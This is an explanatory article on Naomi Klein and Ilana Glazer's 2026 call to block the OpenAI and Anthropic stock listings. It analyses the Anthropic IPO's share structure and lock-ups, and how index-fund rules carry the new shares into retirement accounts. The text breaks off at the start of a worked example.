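# Naomi Klein and Ilana Glazer's call to block the OpenAI and Anthropic stock listings

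## What Klein and Glazer asked for

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, the Guardian ran an opinion column by the writer Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer. They asked American lawmakers to tax billionaires' wealth, beginning in California and New York, and to stop technology companies from selling shares to the general public. The dispute centred on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Klein and Glazer objected that a public share sale enriches a company's existing owners, while ordinary people bear the losses through their retirement savings if the company or its technology fails. Anthropic went public seventeen days after the column ran, in the largest public share sale on record.

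The account below is based on two news reports published the same day as the Guardian column, not on the column itself. They are EconoTimes' *Klein and Glazer Urge Wealth Taxes and a Block on AI IPOs* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message* (2026), whose headline misspells Glazer's name. EconoTimes paraphrased the argument without quoting it, so the premises below are not in Klein and Glazer's own words.

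### The terms of the argument

A private company sells its shares only to a limited group, mostly founders, employees, investment funds and individuals rich enough to meet a legal test. Holders who want to sell must find a buyer themselves or wait for the company to arrange a sale, and the company usually doesn't have to publish its accounts. A public company's shares trade on a stock exchange such as Nasdaq, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy or sell them on any trading day. In return, the company must publish its results every quarter and audited accounts every year.

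An initial public offering (IPO), also called going public or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before the sale, the company must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets. In it the company describes its business, finances, main owners and the risks to buyers. SEC staff send questions, the company amends the document, and the sale can go ahead only once the registration statement becomes effective. A company may first submit a confidential draft, which lets it answer many of the SEC's questions before rivals or journalists can read the document. It must then publish the document at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. OpenAI could therefore announce a filing in June without making its accounts public.

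A 401(k) is a retirement account that an American employer offers to its staff. The worker pays in part of each wage, the employer often adds something, and the money goes into funds from a menu the employer has chosen. The worker isn't guaranteed a particular pension, because the amount depends on how the investments perform. Many of the funds on these menus are index funds. An index fund holds the shares of every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, in the proportions the list sets. When the list's publisher adds a company, the fund's manager buys its shares without judging whether it is a good investment.

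### How Klein came to the question

Klein is a Canadian author, activist and filmmaker whose first book, *No Logo*, attacked the power of global brands. Glazer is an American comedian and actor who created the television comedy *Broad City* with Abbi Jacobson. Klein's reasoning in the column is easier to trace than Glazer's, because Klein has written and spoken about technology companies for years.

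In an April 2021 podcast interview, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Big Tech S3E11* (2021), Klein was worried that these companies were presenting themselves as essential services and using the pandemic to enter new sectors with little resistance. Tierney's *Let Them Eat AI* quotes her in 2023 accusing Microsoft, Google and other giants of taking "the sum total of human knowledge" that software can copy from the internet and locking it up in their own products, many of them aimed at the people whose work had trained the systems.

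In 2026 Klein turned to who owns the AI industry and who pays for it. Klein wrote the book *End Times Fascism* with Astra Taylor, a co-founder of the Debt Collective, a debtors' organisation. Klein also spoke at the People's AI Assembly, alongside other critics of the industry, including New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Klein and Taylor discussed all this on 21 October in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), where Klein described the opposition to AI as "really a resistance to oligarch power".

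Taylor made the financial argument, saying that much of the AI economy runs on "circular" debt financing. The word usually refers to deals in which chip makers and cloud-computing firms invest in AI companies, which then spend the money on those firms' chips and computing power. Trouble at one company can therefore spread to the others. Taylor warned of a crash like the one in 2008, when bad American home loans set off a worldwide banking crisis.

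On the programme, Klein and Taylor said that if the crash came, campaigners should use it as reformers had used the Great Depression, to demand a rebuilding of public services. Twelve days later Klein and Glazer also cited 2008, but to support a request for action before any crash, while the public did not yet own the shares. After the election, on 10 November, Klein (2026) announced another Guardian piece, *The many v the money*, on the need for Congress to take on the oligarchs. The share sales are thus part of a longer argument about wealth and political power, which helps to explain why Klein and Glazer combined a call for a wealth tax with a warning about retirement accounts.

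### The five premises

The case as EconoTimes reported it comes down to five premises. The numbering is a reconstruction.

1. An IPO pays a company's insiders (its founders, employees and earlier investors) and passes the risk of failure to the public.
2. Savers have no say in whether their retirement accounts hold the shares.
3. The companies or their technology may fail, at serious cost to those savers.
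4. The law can block the listings, and it should.
5. Concentrated wealth calls for wealth taxes, starting in California and New York.

The insiders' gain is the easiest part to quantify. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) describes a chart that Steven Rattner, who ran President Obama's task force on the car industry, posted on Anthropic's first trading day. About 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion at that day's close, while the poorest third of American households, some 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. That is roughly $82 million a person against $9,600 a family. The insiders' wealth is on paper, at one day's price, and founders and junior staff are very unlikely to hold similar amounts. The households' total is low partly because many families in that third owe more than they own. A gain for insiders, however large, does not show that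 anyone else has taken over a risk, which depends on who buys the shares, from whom and at what price.

Klein and Glazer warned, according to EconoTimes, that losses could reach retirement accounts even where the saver had no say over which stocks the account held. This lack of consent matters to the case in its own right, since few people would ask Congress to prevent losses on shares that investors chose to buy. If the warning is correct, a listing differs from an ordinary gamble because some people would be betting without knowing it. Consent is also a matter of degree. Many savers can switch to another fund on their employer's menu, though a right that hardly anyone uses may not count for much.

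Klein and Glazer treated two kinds of failure as one. A technology can disappoint and drag down every company that sells it, or it can work well while a particular company goes under because rivals undercut it or its debts fall due too early. Railway investors in the nineteenth century lost money in the second way. A saver who holds only the failed company's shares loses in both cases, but one who holds the whole market may lose on one AI company and gain on its competitor, or on firms that use the technology cheaply. The column's three examples were the 2008 crisis, the blood-testing company Theranos, which collapsed in a fraud scandal, and the June IPO of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. These are quite different, and the case for a serious loss to savers depends on which of them an AI company most resembles.

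The premise about the law is that lawmakers can block the listings and that they should. EconoTimes mentions "legal measures to block further technology IPOs" but no particular statute or mechanism. That wording could cover a great many companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Existing rules mostly govern how a company sells its shares and behaves afterwards. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* lists obligations of this kind, including those on regulatory filings, financial reporting, corporate governance and insider trading. A power to forbid the sale because savers might lose money would go further than these rules.

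Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion piece published earlier, on 13 October, made a narrower proposal to delay the listings on safety grounds. It argued that a company should not disclose a risk of catastrophe to humanity and then sell shares to the public before any public authority can evaluate that risk or stop deployment. The delay would therefore end once Congress had created such an authority. Klein and Glazer's block, as reported, has no such end point. Their reason also differs, because a regulator able to halt a dangerous model would answer the October objection but would not help a worker whose 401(k) holds an overpriced share.

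The two states were at different stages on wealth taxes. A health care workers' union, advised by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, had got a measure onto California's November ballot. Saez and Zucman (2026) describe it in *The Case for California's Billionaire Wealth Tax* as a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth, payable over five years. They write that it would be the first tax anywhere aimed at billionaires' combined personal and business wealth. California's voters, not the lawmakers whom Klein and Glazer were addressing, would decide on it the day after the column appeared.

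In New York the demand was looser. In April Mamdani, Stiglitz and Zucman (2026), the mayor and two economists, called on the state to raise taxes on the rich and on large corporations, to close the city's budget gap and pay for services such as housing and childcare. They also pointed to a new city tax on pieds-à-terre, homes that the owner uses only part of the time. That tax falls on property, not a founder's shares. Wealth-tax legislation in New York would have to go further than what they described.

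Zucman directly connects the tax with the listings. The International Bar Association reports that Zucman warned about the concentration of capital from the SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs, and quotes the economist on a "fundamental tension in democratic societies" between extreme wealth and a working democracy. This argument is about political power, so it would hold even if every saver who bought Anthropic shares made money on them.

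For that reason, someone could accept some of the five premises and reject others. They could agree that insiders profit, that savers do not choose these investments and that the companies may fail, yet prefer a milder remedy than a ban, such as keeping newly listed companies out of retirement funds for a few years. They could also support the wealth tax and let the listings proceed. The two remedies conflict slightly, because a wealth tax requires a valuation and a stock exchange provides a daily price for a founder's shares. If the IPO were blocked, the tax authorities would have to estimate their value.

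### The filings and the election

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | OpenAI announces that it has submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in confidence and has not decided on timing |
| September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tells Fortune that the company will not go public in 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its registration statement publicly |
| 2 November | The Guardian publishes Klein and Glazer's column |
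| 3 November | Americans vote in the midterm elections |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq |

The column came out a week after Anthropic's public filing. EconoTimes noted that the registration statement was not yet effective and that Anthropic had set no date for the sale. Klein and Glazer gave no timetable for either company. The sale turned out to be seventeen days away, which left very little time for Congress to pass a law. Voters were about to elect a new Congress, but its members would not take their seats until January, so only the outgoing Congress could have acted in time to stop Anthropic.

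The political moment suited the tax better than the call to block the listings. In *The Anti-Billionaire Midterms*, Blanc (2026) counts 25 of the Democrats' 32 Senate candidates as having explicitly run against the billionaire class. Blanc was arguing against the claim that moderates had won the party its majorities, and the count depends on how one defines "explicitly". Still, it suggests that the party was ready to hear proposals to tax great fortunes, though a candidate could easily oppose billionaires without wanting to close the stock market to technology companies.

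The request to block the listings is now out of date for Anthropic but remains open for OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing only for 2026 when he spoke to a magazine in September. If that is still the plan, the company could list in 2027 at the earliest. His remark does not bind the company, which had said in June that its confidential filing gave it the option of going public sooner if that proved best. Whether OpenAI has changed its plans since September is unconfirmed.

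### Replies

Searches for Klein's and Glazer's names found the two news reports but no direct reply to the column from OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else. This is weak evidence that nobody replied, because the searches could have missed a rebuttal that named neither writer.

Others made some of the same arguments without responding to Klein and Glazer. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* reports that demonstrators gathered at Nasdaq's site in New York when Anthropic's shares began trading, and puts the banks' fees from the offering at $550 million. Campaigners quoted that day in Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) wanted to tax the wealth that AI listings create. One argued that AI money had already distorted the balance of power in American democracy and that billions more would now be available to shape the rules.

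On 3 December, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, introduced its *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) with the point that people can bear the risks of an AI downturn without owning any AI shares. Klein and Glazer could take that as support, since it means a failure would hurt more people. But if a crash would reach workers through their jobs, or through the other companies in their retirement funds, keeping OpenAI off the stock exchange would protect them from only part of it.

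## Who carries the risk when a company sells shares to the public

Klein and Glazer's first premise combines two claims, that an IPO pays the insiders and that it transfers the risk of failure to the public. An IPO can pay insiders without transferring much of that risk, depending on whose shares the company puts up for sale.

### New shares and existing shares

Suppose some founders own all 90 shares of a firm, and the firm creates 10 new shares and sells them to the public at $10 each. The firm receives the $100. The founders get no cash, and their 90 shares are now 90 per cent of the firm instead of all of it. Bankers call this a primary sale. In a secondary sale, the founders sell 10 of their own shares and keep the $100, and the firm receives nothing.

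If the firm later fails, the public loses $100 whether the sale was primary or secondary. The founders lose everything they had in the firm if the sale was primary, but if it was secondary they keep the $100 they received for their shares, so only a secondary sale is an exit.

Anthropic's offering contained both kinds. On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then bought 147 million more new shares, using an option they hold in case orders exceed the supply. When the deal closed two days later, Anthropic also announced a private sale at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

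| Sold at $83 | Shares (millions) | Amount | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares, base offering | 956.4 | $79.4bn | Anthropic |
| New shares, banks' option | 147.0 | $12.2bn | Anthropic |
| Existing shares | 23.6 | $1.96bn | The seven founders |
| New shares, private sale | 313.3 | $26.0bn | Anthropic |

Insiders supplied 2.4 per cent of the base offering, or 2.1 per cent including the option shares. The seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus and the founders' trading reports. Their sales account for all 23,648,646 existing shares in the sale, so no employee, venture fund or corporate backer sold any shares in the offering.

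Each founder seems to have chosen an amount of money to raise and set the number of shares to match. At $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic first advertised, 3,378,378 shares come to almost exactly $250 million. Investors then ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. The last preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offered 825 million shares the day before pricing. Anthropic added 155 million, all newly issued. The founders did not sell more shares, but the higher price brought each of them about $30 million extra.

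Anthropic's founders were not reacting to a falling share price when they sold. They had disclosed the number of shares on 10 November, nine days before trading began, and sold at a price the banks fixed before the public could trade. This weakens the popular complaint, made in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026), that they sold while the price was falling.

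The banks were also certain to be paid. A group of 22, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, bought the shares in the base offering for 56 cents less than the $83 at which they resold them, earning $550 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $536.7 million of this and the founders paid $13.3 million. Goldman and Morgan Stanley earned $113 million each, according to Chittum's *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (2026). The rate was low, at 0.68 per cent, and the banks charged nothing on the option shares. On small IPOs the fee can reach 7 per cent, which here would have been $5.7 billion.

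### How much of the company the public bought

The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, and the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The base offering of 980 million shares was therefore about 5.4 per cent of the company. Including the option, the 1.127 billion shares sold were about 6.3 per cent.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes a lower count from the prospectus, 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale, which makes the public's portion 8.4 per cent. That count includes only shares that already exist. The figure of 18 billion fits what bankers call a fully diluted count, which adds shares the company may have to issue later to employees with stock awards and to lenders whose notes convert into shares. The difference between the two counts also explains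 why published values for the same evening differ by almost half a trillion dollars. Chittum gave $1.27 trillion and called it fully diluted, but it is close to the closing price multiplied by the existing shares alone.

Using the lower count helps Klein and Glazer's case, because it puts more of the risk on the public. Even so, insiders held about 11.9 billion shares, or 89 per cent, after the sale. At the closing price, their shares were worth around $1.16 trillion and the public's about $110 billion. If Anthropic had collapsed overnight, the public would have borne roughly 8 per cent of the loss.

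Each founder had sold about 1.4 per cent of their stake and kept some 237 million shares, worth $23 billion. Each would lose $237 million if the share price fell by $1, so a fall of about $1.20 would cancel out the proceeds of the sale. According to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. This affects who eventually benefits from the shares but doesn't change who loses if the price falls.

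The corporate backers were also heavily exposed. *In These Times*, citing the *New York Times*, valued Google's $33 billion investment at more than $140 billion on the day of the listing, and Amazon's $18 billion investment at more than $250 billion. Neither company sold shares in the offering, and Google bought more.

Counting losses in dollars somewhat overstates the risk that insiders carry. Google would lose money on its original investment only if the price fell by about three-quarters, whereas someone who bought at $83 is losing money at $82. A founder whose shares lost nine-tenths of their value would still have more than $2 billion in stock, besides the $280 million in cash. Someone who lost the same percentage on a large part of their savings might have to work for several more years.

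### When insiders can sell

These proportions are for a single evening. Most of the insiders' shares were under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after the IPO. Banks ask for lock-ups because insiders selling many shares at once would lower the value of the shares the banks' clients had just bought.

Anthropic's lock-up let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell a tenth of their locked-up holdings from the first morning, up to 315 million shares. In *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026), Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, says Anthropic was unique in having so many shares free of any lock-up. These shares were outside the offering and made up the largest possible sale by existing shareholders that day, worth $30.6 billion at the closing price, more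 than fifteen times what the founders sold.

Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but it is unknown how many of those shares the staff sold, because ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. Anthropic's eight directors and officers do have to report theirs, and Novaknown found that none of them had reported a sale on the open market by 26 November. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price. If the staff had sold everything they could, the public would have borne about 11 cents of each dollar lost, up from about 8.

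More shares become available for sale in batches. MarketWatch took the dates and amounts below from the prospectus. The running totals include the shares sold in the offering, and the percentages are of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding at the listing.

| Date | Newly free to sell, at most | Running total | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315m, plus the 1.127bn in the offering | 1.44bn | 11% |
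| 15 December | 303m | 1.75bn | 13% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303m | 2.05bn | 15% |
| 19 January | 353m | 2.40bn | 18% |
| 2 February | 353m | 2.75bn | 21% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7bn | 4.45bn | 33% |

More shares can be sold after each set of results until the lock-up ends for everyone, about a year after the listing. The founders can sell up to 29 per cent of their holdings about 180 days after the first day of trading, in mid-May 2027. That is about 69 million shares each, worth $6.7 billion at the first-day close, or about 24 times what they sold in the IPO.

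The first premise fits this later period better than it fits the offering. Not counting shares sold in the offering itself, insiders could have sold about 12 per cent of the company by early February and about 25 per cent after the annual results, and the money would go to them rather than to Anthropic. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, accepts that insiders may never put some of these shares up for sale. He worries that the extra supply could drag the price down even if the business does well. That would hurt insiders who still held shares as well as people who had already bought.

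### Who could buy at $83

Some outside investors got better terms than others. The banks running an IPO set the offer price the evening before trading and choose which clients may buy at that price, a process called allotment. Orders were about six times the supply, so many applicants received fewer shares than they wanted or none.

The shares went mainly to large institutions, along with some favoured individuals. Anthropic had reserved up to 20 per cent of the offering for customers of retail brokerages, about double the usual proportion. That was at most 196 million shares of the base offering, worth $16.3 billion. Small investors could take part, but anyone without an allotment had to wait until 11:50 the next morning, when the first trade took place at $111.50.

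An investor who put $10,000 into shares at the offer price had about $11,700 at the close, a gain of 17 per cent. The same sum invested at the opening price was worth about $8,700, a loss of 13 per cent. Those who bought at the opening price probably included many people whose orders at $83 had gone unfilled, and others who had never applied.

The people who bought at 11:50 paid whoever was selling, and Anthropic got none of the money. Some sellers may have been bank clients taking a quick profit on their allotment, and others may have been employees using the gap in the lock-up. No public record shows which sellers were which. The difference matters to the premise because an employee who sold at $111.50 passed the risk from an insider to the public, at a very good price, while a hedge fund that sold passed it from one outsider to another.

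If shares are worth $97.17 and a company sells them at $83, however, the first buyers gain at the expense of the existing owners. The gap came to about $20 billion across the offering and the private sale, which Tully, drawing on Ritter, called the largest sum any company had left on the table in an IPO. Each founder gave up about $48 million in the same way. Anthropic might have kept some of that money by holding a Dutch auction, in which investors bid and all the winners pay the lowest successful price.

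The $20 billion estimate is generous because it assumes that buyers would have taken all 1.44 billion shares at the first day's closing price. By the next evening the shares had fallen to $88.30, erasing nearly two-thirds of the gap. The winners were mostly clients the banks had picked, and Tully expects the banks to recover part of the gain through commissions from those clients.

### Blakeley's case and the reply to it

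The day before trading began, the British writer Grace Blakeley (2026) argued in *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* that the company, its founders and the bankers were "guaranteed a payday", while everyone else bore the risks. She saw the signs of a late-stage bubble in the AI industry: share prices out of line with earnings, rising debt, investors buying insurance against defaults, and money circulating among the same few large companies.

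The bubble gives this argument its force, because an overpriced sale of new shares enriches the existing owners even if none of them sells. Suppose a business has 17 shares, each really worth $40, and sells one new share for $83. (The ratio of old shares to new is close to Anthropic's on the fully diluted count.) The business is now worth 17 × $40 + $83, or $763, which is $42.39 for each of the 18 shares. The buyer has lost $40.61, and each of the 17 old shares has gained $2.39. Those gains add up to the buyer's loss. So the existing owners could still have gained at the buyers' expense even though 98 per cent of the public offering's proceeds went to Anthropic.

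Some of that money will also go to companies that already own part of Anthropic. According to In These Times, Anthropic's bills for computing up to the mid-2030s include a minimum of $121.3 billion to Google, as well as $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, counted nearly $900 billion of spending commitments and pointed out that nobody had audited the company's 2026 results. Scherer expected workers, small investors and retirees to be left "holding the bag" when the bills came due. On this view, the new shareholders' cash keeps the company going until its suppliers have collected their payments and its insiders' lock-ups have ended, and the founders keep control of most shareholder votes throughout.

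The usual reply is that buyers take on this risk in return for a share of any gain. The shares sold to the public carry the same rights as all of Anthropic's other ordinary shares, except for voting and conversion rights, so when the price rises, a buyer gains as many dollars per share as a founder. Buyers also benefit if the shares are underpriced. If the business in the example were really worth $120 a share, a buyer at $83 would gain about $35 a share at the old owners' expense. Anthropic disclosed the danger, giving 93 of the 335 pages in its October prospectus to risk factors.

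This reply refutes the claim that everyone else bears the risks, because insiders bore most of them on the first evening. It is weaker against the claim about price. Signs of a bubble across an industry do not establish what one company is worth, so Blakeley's evidence does not show that $83 was too much. But the buyers did come late. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so the price already reflected a good deal of success. The usual justification for the earlier investors' larger gain is that they took a chance on a less proven company.

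The reply also depends on buyers having agreed to accept risk for a possible gain. Those who paid $83 or $111.50 agreed to this, but a worker whose retirement fund buys the shares automatically has not.

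## How new shares enter retirement accounts without the saver choosing them

Suppose a worker joined a company in January 2026 and ignored the forms about retirement savings. Her employer enrolled her in its 401(k) anyway and put a few per cent of each wage into the plan's default fund. If that fund was one of Vanguard's, she probably owned a small amount of Anthropic stock within a week of the listing. She had not chosen it, and her statement would list only the default fund. This is the situation behind Klein and Glazer's second premise, that savers have no say in whether their retirement accounts hold the shares.

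Since 2025 federal law has required most newly created 401(k) plans to enrol staff automatically, though workers may opt out. The default is usually a target-date fund, a ready-made mix of shares and bonds for people who expect to retire around a given year. Vanguard keeps the records for plans covering nearly five million people. At the end of 2024, about six in ten of these savers had their whole account in a single target-date fund, though some had chosen it themselves. Many of their employers are large, so the national proportion may be lower.

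The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, counted about $10 trillion in 401(k)s in late 2025. In its studies from early in the decade, index funds held around two-fifths of the money in larger plans. If the same proportion applied to all plans today, index funds would hold about $4 trillion. This estimate is rough, and probably low because the proportion had been rising.

### One share's route to the worker

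Anthropic sold new shares at $83 on 18 November. Investment firms that received them from the banks could sell them on Nasdaq the next day. The shares could reach a worker's retirement account through an index fund only after an index provider, the business that publishes the list of stocks the fund copies, added Anthropic to its list.

Vanguard's target-date funds hold their American shares through its total-market fund, which tracks an index that the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) used to publish. Morningstar has since taken over the CRSP indexes and calls them the mainstay of US retirement plans. Vanguard (2026) announced in April that it would add "Morningstar" to the fund's name without changing how it runs the fund.

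Morningstar adds a large new company to its indexes after about five trading days. Anthropic's fifth trading day was Wednesday 25 November. On that timetable, Vanguard had to buy at around that day's close, regardless of the price.

The fund had $2.3 trillion at the end of June, roughly 3.6 per cent of the value of the US share market. To match the index, it needs about 3.6 per cent of the tradable shares of every company in it. For Anthropic, that is about 40 million shares. The manager can pay for them with new contributions or by selling a little of every other holding.

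Vanguard's target-date funds own units of the total-market fund, so they acquired their stake in Anthropic when that fund bought shares, without having to trade themselves. The worker still had the same number of units in the same target-date fund, and no extra money had left her wages, but a small part of what she had invested in other American companies was now in Anthropic.

The timing turned out well for the saver. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the shares closed below $83 on 25 November and at $121.04 on 3 December. If Vanguard bought at the close on 25 November, its savers paid slightly less than the banks' chosen clients had, and far less than buyers in the first trade, at $111.50.

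Other savers in default funds will get the shares later, or have none for a year, because some managers build target-date funds from Russell indexes or the S&P 500 and others employ people to pick the shares. When a worker gets the shares therefore depends on which index her employer's chosen fund copies, if it copies one.

### What the indexes require

Most index providers weight a company by its float, the part of its shares that the public can trade. They leave out shares that founders and strategic investors hold, and usually those still under a lock-up. A company worth $1 trillion with 6 per cent of its shares in public hands therefore counts as a $60 billion company. In *What Anthropic’s IPO Means for Your Index Fund*, McCann (2026) expected the near-term effect on most index funds to be limited for this reason.

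The providers differ more over how long a company must wait and what it must show.

| Index | Wait for a very large IPO | Profit test | Minimum float | Basis of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US total market (formerly CRSP) | About 5 trading days | None | 10%, or a minimum dollar value | Float |
| S&P Total Market | About 5 trading days | None | 10%, or a minimum dollar value | Float |
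| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | None | 5% | Float |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | None | None | Listed value, up to three times float |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | Yes | 10% | Float |

To join the S&P 500, a company must have made a profit under standard US accounting rules both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. A company that passes this test may still be left out, because a committee makes the final choice and considers the balance between industries. The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, and Nasdaq picks them mainly by size.

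### The changes of 2026

Until this year, a newly listed company generally had to trade for at least three full calendar months before it could join the Nasdaq-100, and then wait for the yearly review in December or for another member to drop out. In February, with SpaceX preparing to list, Nasdaq proposed a fast-entry rule for very large new listings. It approved the rule in March and put it into effect on 1 May.

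A new company qualifies for the index if its full market value would place it among the 40 largest members (Nasdaq, 2026). Nasdaq measures this at the end of the seventh trading day, announces the result after the tenth and normally adds the company after the fifteenth. Unlisted shares, such as those a founder keeps for extra votes, count towards the company's ranking but not its weight in the index.

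Nasdaq also changed how it treats companies with a small float. Since June 2024 it had excluded any company with less than 10 per cent of its shares in public hands. A company that met this minimum was weighted at its full listed value, so one with a 10 per cent float could have ten times the weight its tradable shares would justify. Nasdaq dropped the minimum and limited the weight to three times the float, after proposing five times.

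Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion with a float of $60 billion. The index would count the company at three times its float, or $180 billion, which in March was about 1 per cent of the index. Funds with $600 billion tracking the index would need to buy about $6 billion of the shares, or 10 per cent of the float. This answers the fear that the multiple would force funds to buy more shares than existed, but they would still buy about three times as much as they would if the index were weighted purely by float.

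Under the old rules, Anthropic would have entered later and at a much heavier weight. Its float of about 8 per cent was too small, but releases from the lock-up will soon take it past 10 per cent. Nasdaq could then have admitted it at full value, probably in December 2027, or sooner if another company left. The new rules bring it in about a year earlier at roughly a quarter of that weight. They stop limiting a company's weight once its float passes a third of its listed shares, which Anthropic's could do after it publishes its 2026 results.

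FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes, adopted its own fast-entry rule on 26 May. A company large enough for the top 500 now joins after its fifth trading day (FTSE Russell, 2026). FTSE Russell did not change its minimums for float and voting rights. According to Vanguard's (2026) comparison of the main providers' rules, MSCI's equivalent wait is about ten trading days.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, by contrast, decided not to loosen the entry rules for the S&P 500. In an April consultation, it proposed cutting the index's waiting period to six months and exempting the very largest companies from the profit and float tests (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). It rejected all three changes on 4 June, explaining that size alone should not justify an exception and that the existing rules already gave the index broad coverage of the market (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026).

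S&P loosened the float rule for its total-market indexes, and Anthropic needed that change. S&P normally leaves shares that the banks have an option to buy out of a new company's float. Without them, Anthropic's float was about 7 per cent, below the old minimum of 10 per cent. A company can now qualify instead if its float is worth at least a tenth of the total value of the hundredth-largest company. That company was worth $112 billion at the end of 2025, so the minimum was around $11 billion, and Anthropic's float was worth more than seven times as much.

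Nasdaq (2026) reported that asset managers and index fund managers who replied to its consultation on the change mostly supported fast entry, and some wanted it to be faster still. Several individual investors objected, in almost identical wording, that a shorter wait would give the market less time to settle on a price and could steer savings into unproven or overvalued companies. The similar wording suggests a campaign, but the objections could still be right.

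Parekh (2026), in *AI*, made the same objection by comparing index funds to geese that Nasdaq force-feeds with new shares. The comparison conveys that the funds can't choose what they buy, but it fits the Nasdaq-100 better than the total-market index behind Vanguard's default funds, where quick entry is an old practice. Vanguard notes in *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) that the former CRSP indexes have long admitted companies of all sizes within five trading days. The worker from January would therefore have acquired new shares early even without Nasdaq's new rule, although a company with a float as small as Anthropic's might once have had to wait to enter the index.

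### When Anthropic joins

The weights below are estimates. For the total-market and Russell indexes, each weight is the value of the shares sold in the offering divided by the approximate value of the index.

| Index | Entry | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US total market | After the close on 25 November, on the usual timetable | 0.15% |
| S&P Total Market | Around the end of November, on the usual timetable | 0.15% to 0.2% |
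| Russell 1000 | Due after the close on 11 December | 0.2% at the 3 December price |
| Nasdaq-100 | Due before the open on 21 December | 0.75% to 1.5% |
| S&P 500 | Late 2027 at the earliest | None yet |

The two December dates are later than the usual timetables because both providers have reviews scheduled that month. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reported before the listing that the providers could add Anthropic as part of those reviews. Anthropic met Russell's size requirement, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026) gives as $17.942 billion of investable value, less than a quarter of what the base offering raised.

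Anthropic's seventh trading day was 30 November, the last day Nasdaq could measure it for the December review. If it had listed one day later, Nasdaq's rules would have delayed its entry until at least five trading days after 21 December. Without a review that month, it would have joined on 11 December.

The range for the Nasdaq-100 reflects two estimates of how much the funds will buy. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that products with more than $800 billion follow the index and are estimated to buy $6 billion of the shares, $4.5 billion of it through the Invesco QQQ fund. That implies an index weight of about 0.75 per cent. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion, which implies about 1.5 per cent. Much of the difference may be due to the share price, which rose by nearly half in the six trading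 sessions to 3 December.

The bank Berenberg expected funds tracking the main indexes to buy more than $19 billion of shares in the first month, according to Business Standard. Another firm, Intropic, estimated that these purchases would equal 29 per cent of the shares sold in the IPO. This would give existing shareholders a large group of buyers who accept the market price.

The buying dates are also public, so traders can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. Savers bear that cost, although it never appears as a fee. Carsten Hesse of Berenberg thought the later dates would slightly reduce the pressure on the price. In Anthropic's first two weeks, the earliest index funds got the best deal because they bought on 25 November, before most of the rise. Funds that buy in December may pay much more. Critics of fast entry worry about funds buying before a price has settled. Anthropic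 is only one case to the contrary, and its price could still fall below what the early funds paid.

In *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*, FitzGerald (2026) points out that many savers wrongly assume their S&P 500 fund has already bought the shares. Anthropic cannot join the index until it has traded for twelve months, which will be November 2027 at the earliest, and its losses could keep it out for longer.

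### A saver with $100,000

The size of a saver's holding depends on three things:

holding = balance × share in US stocks × (company's counted value ÷ index total)

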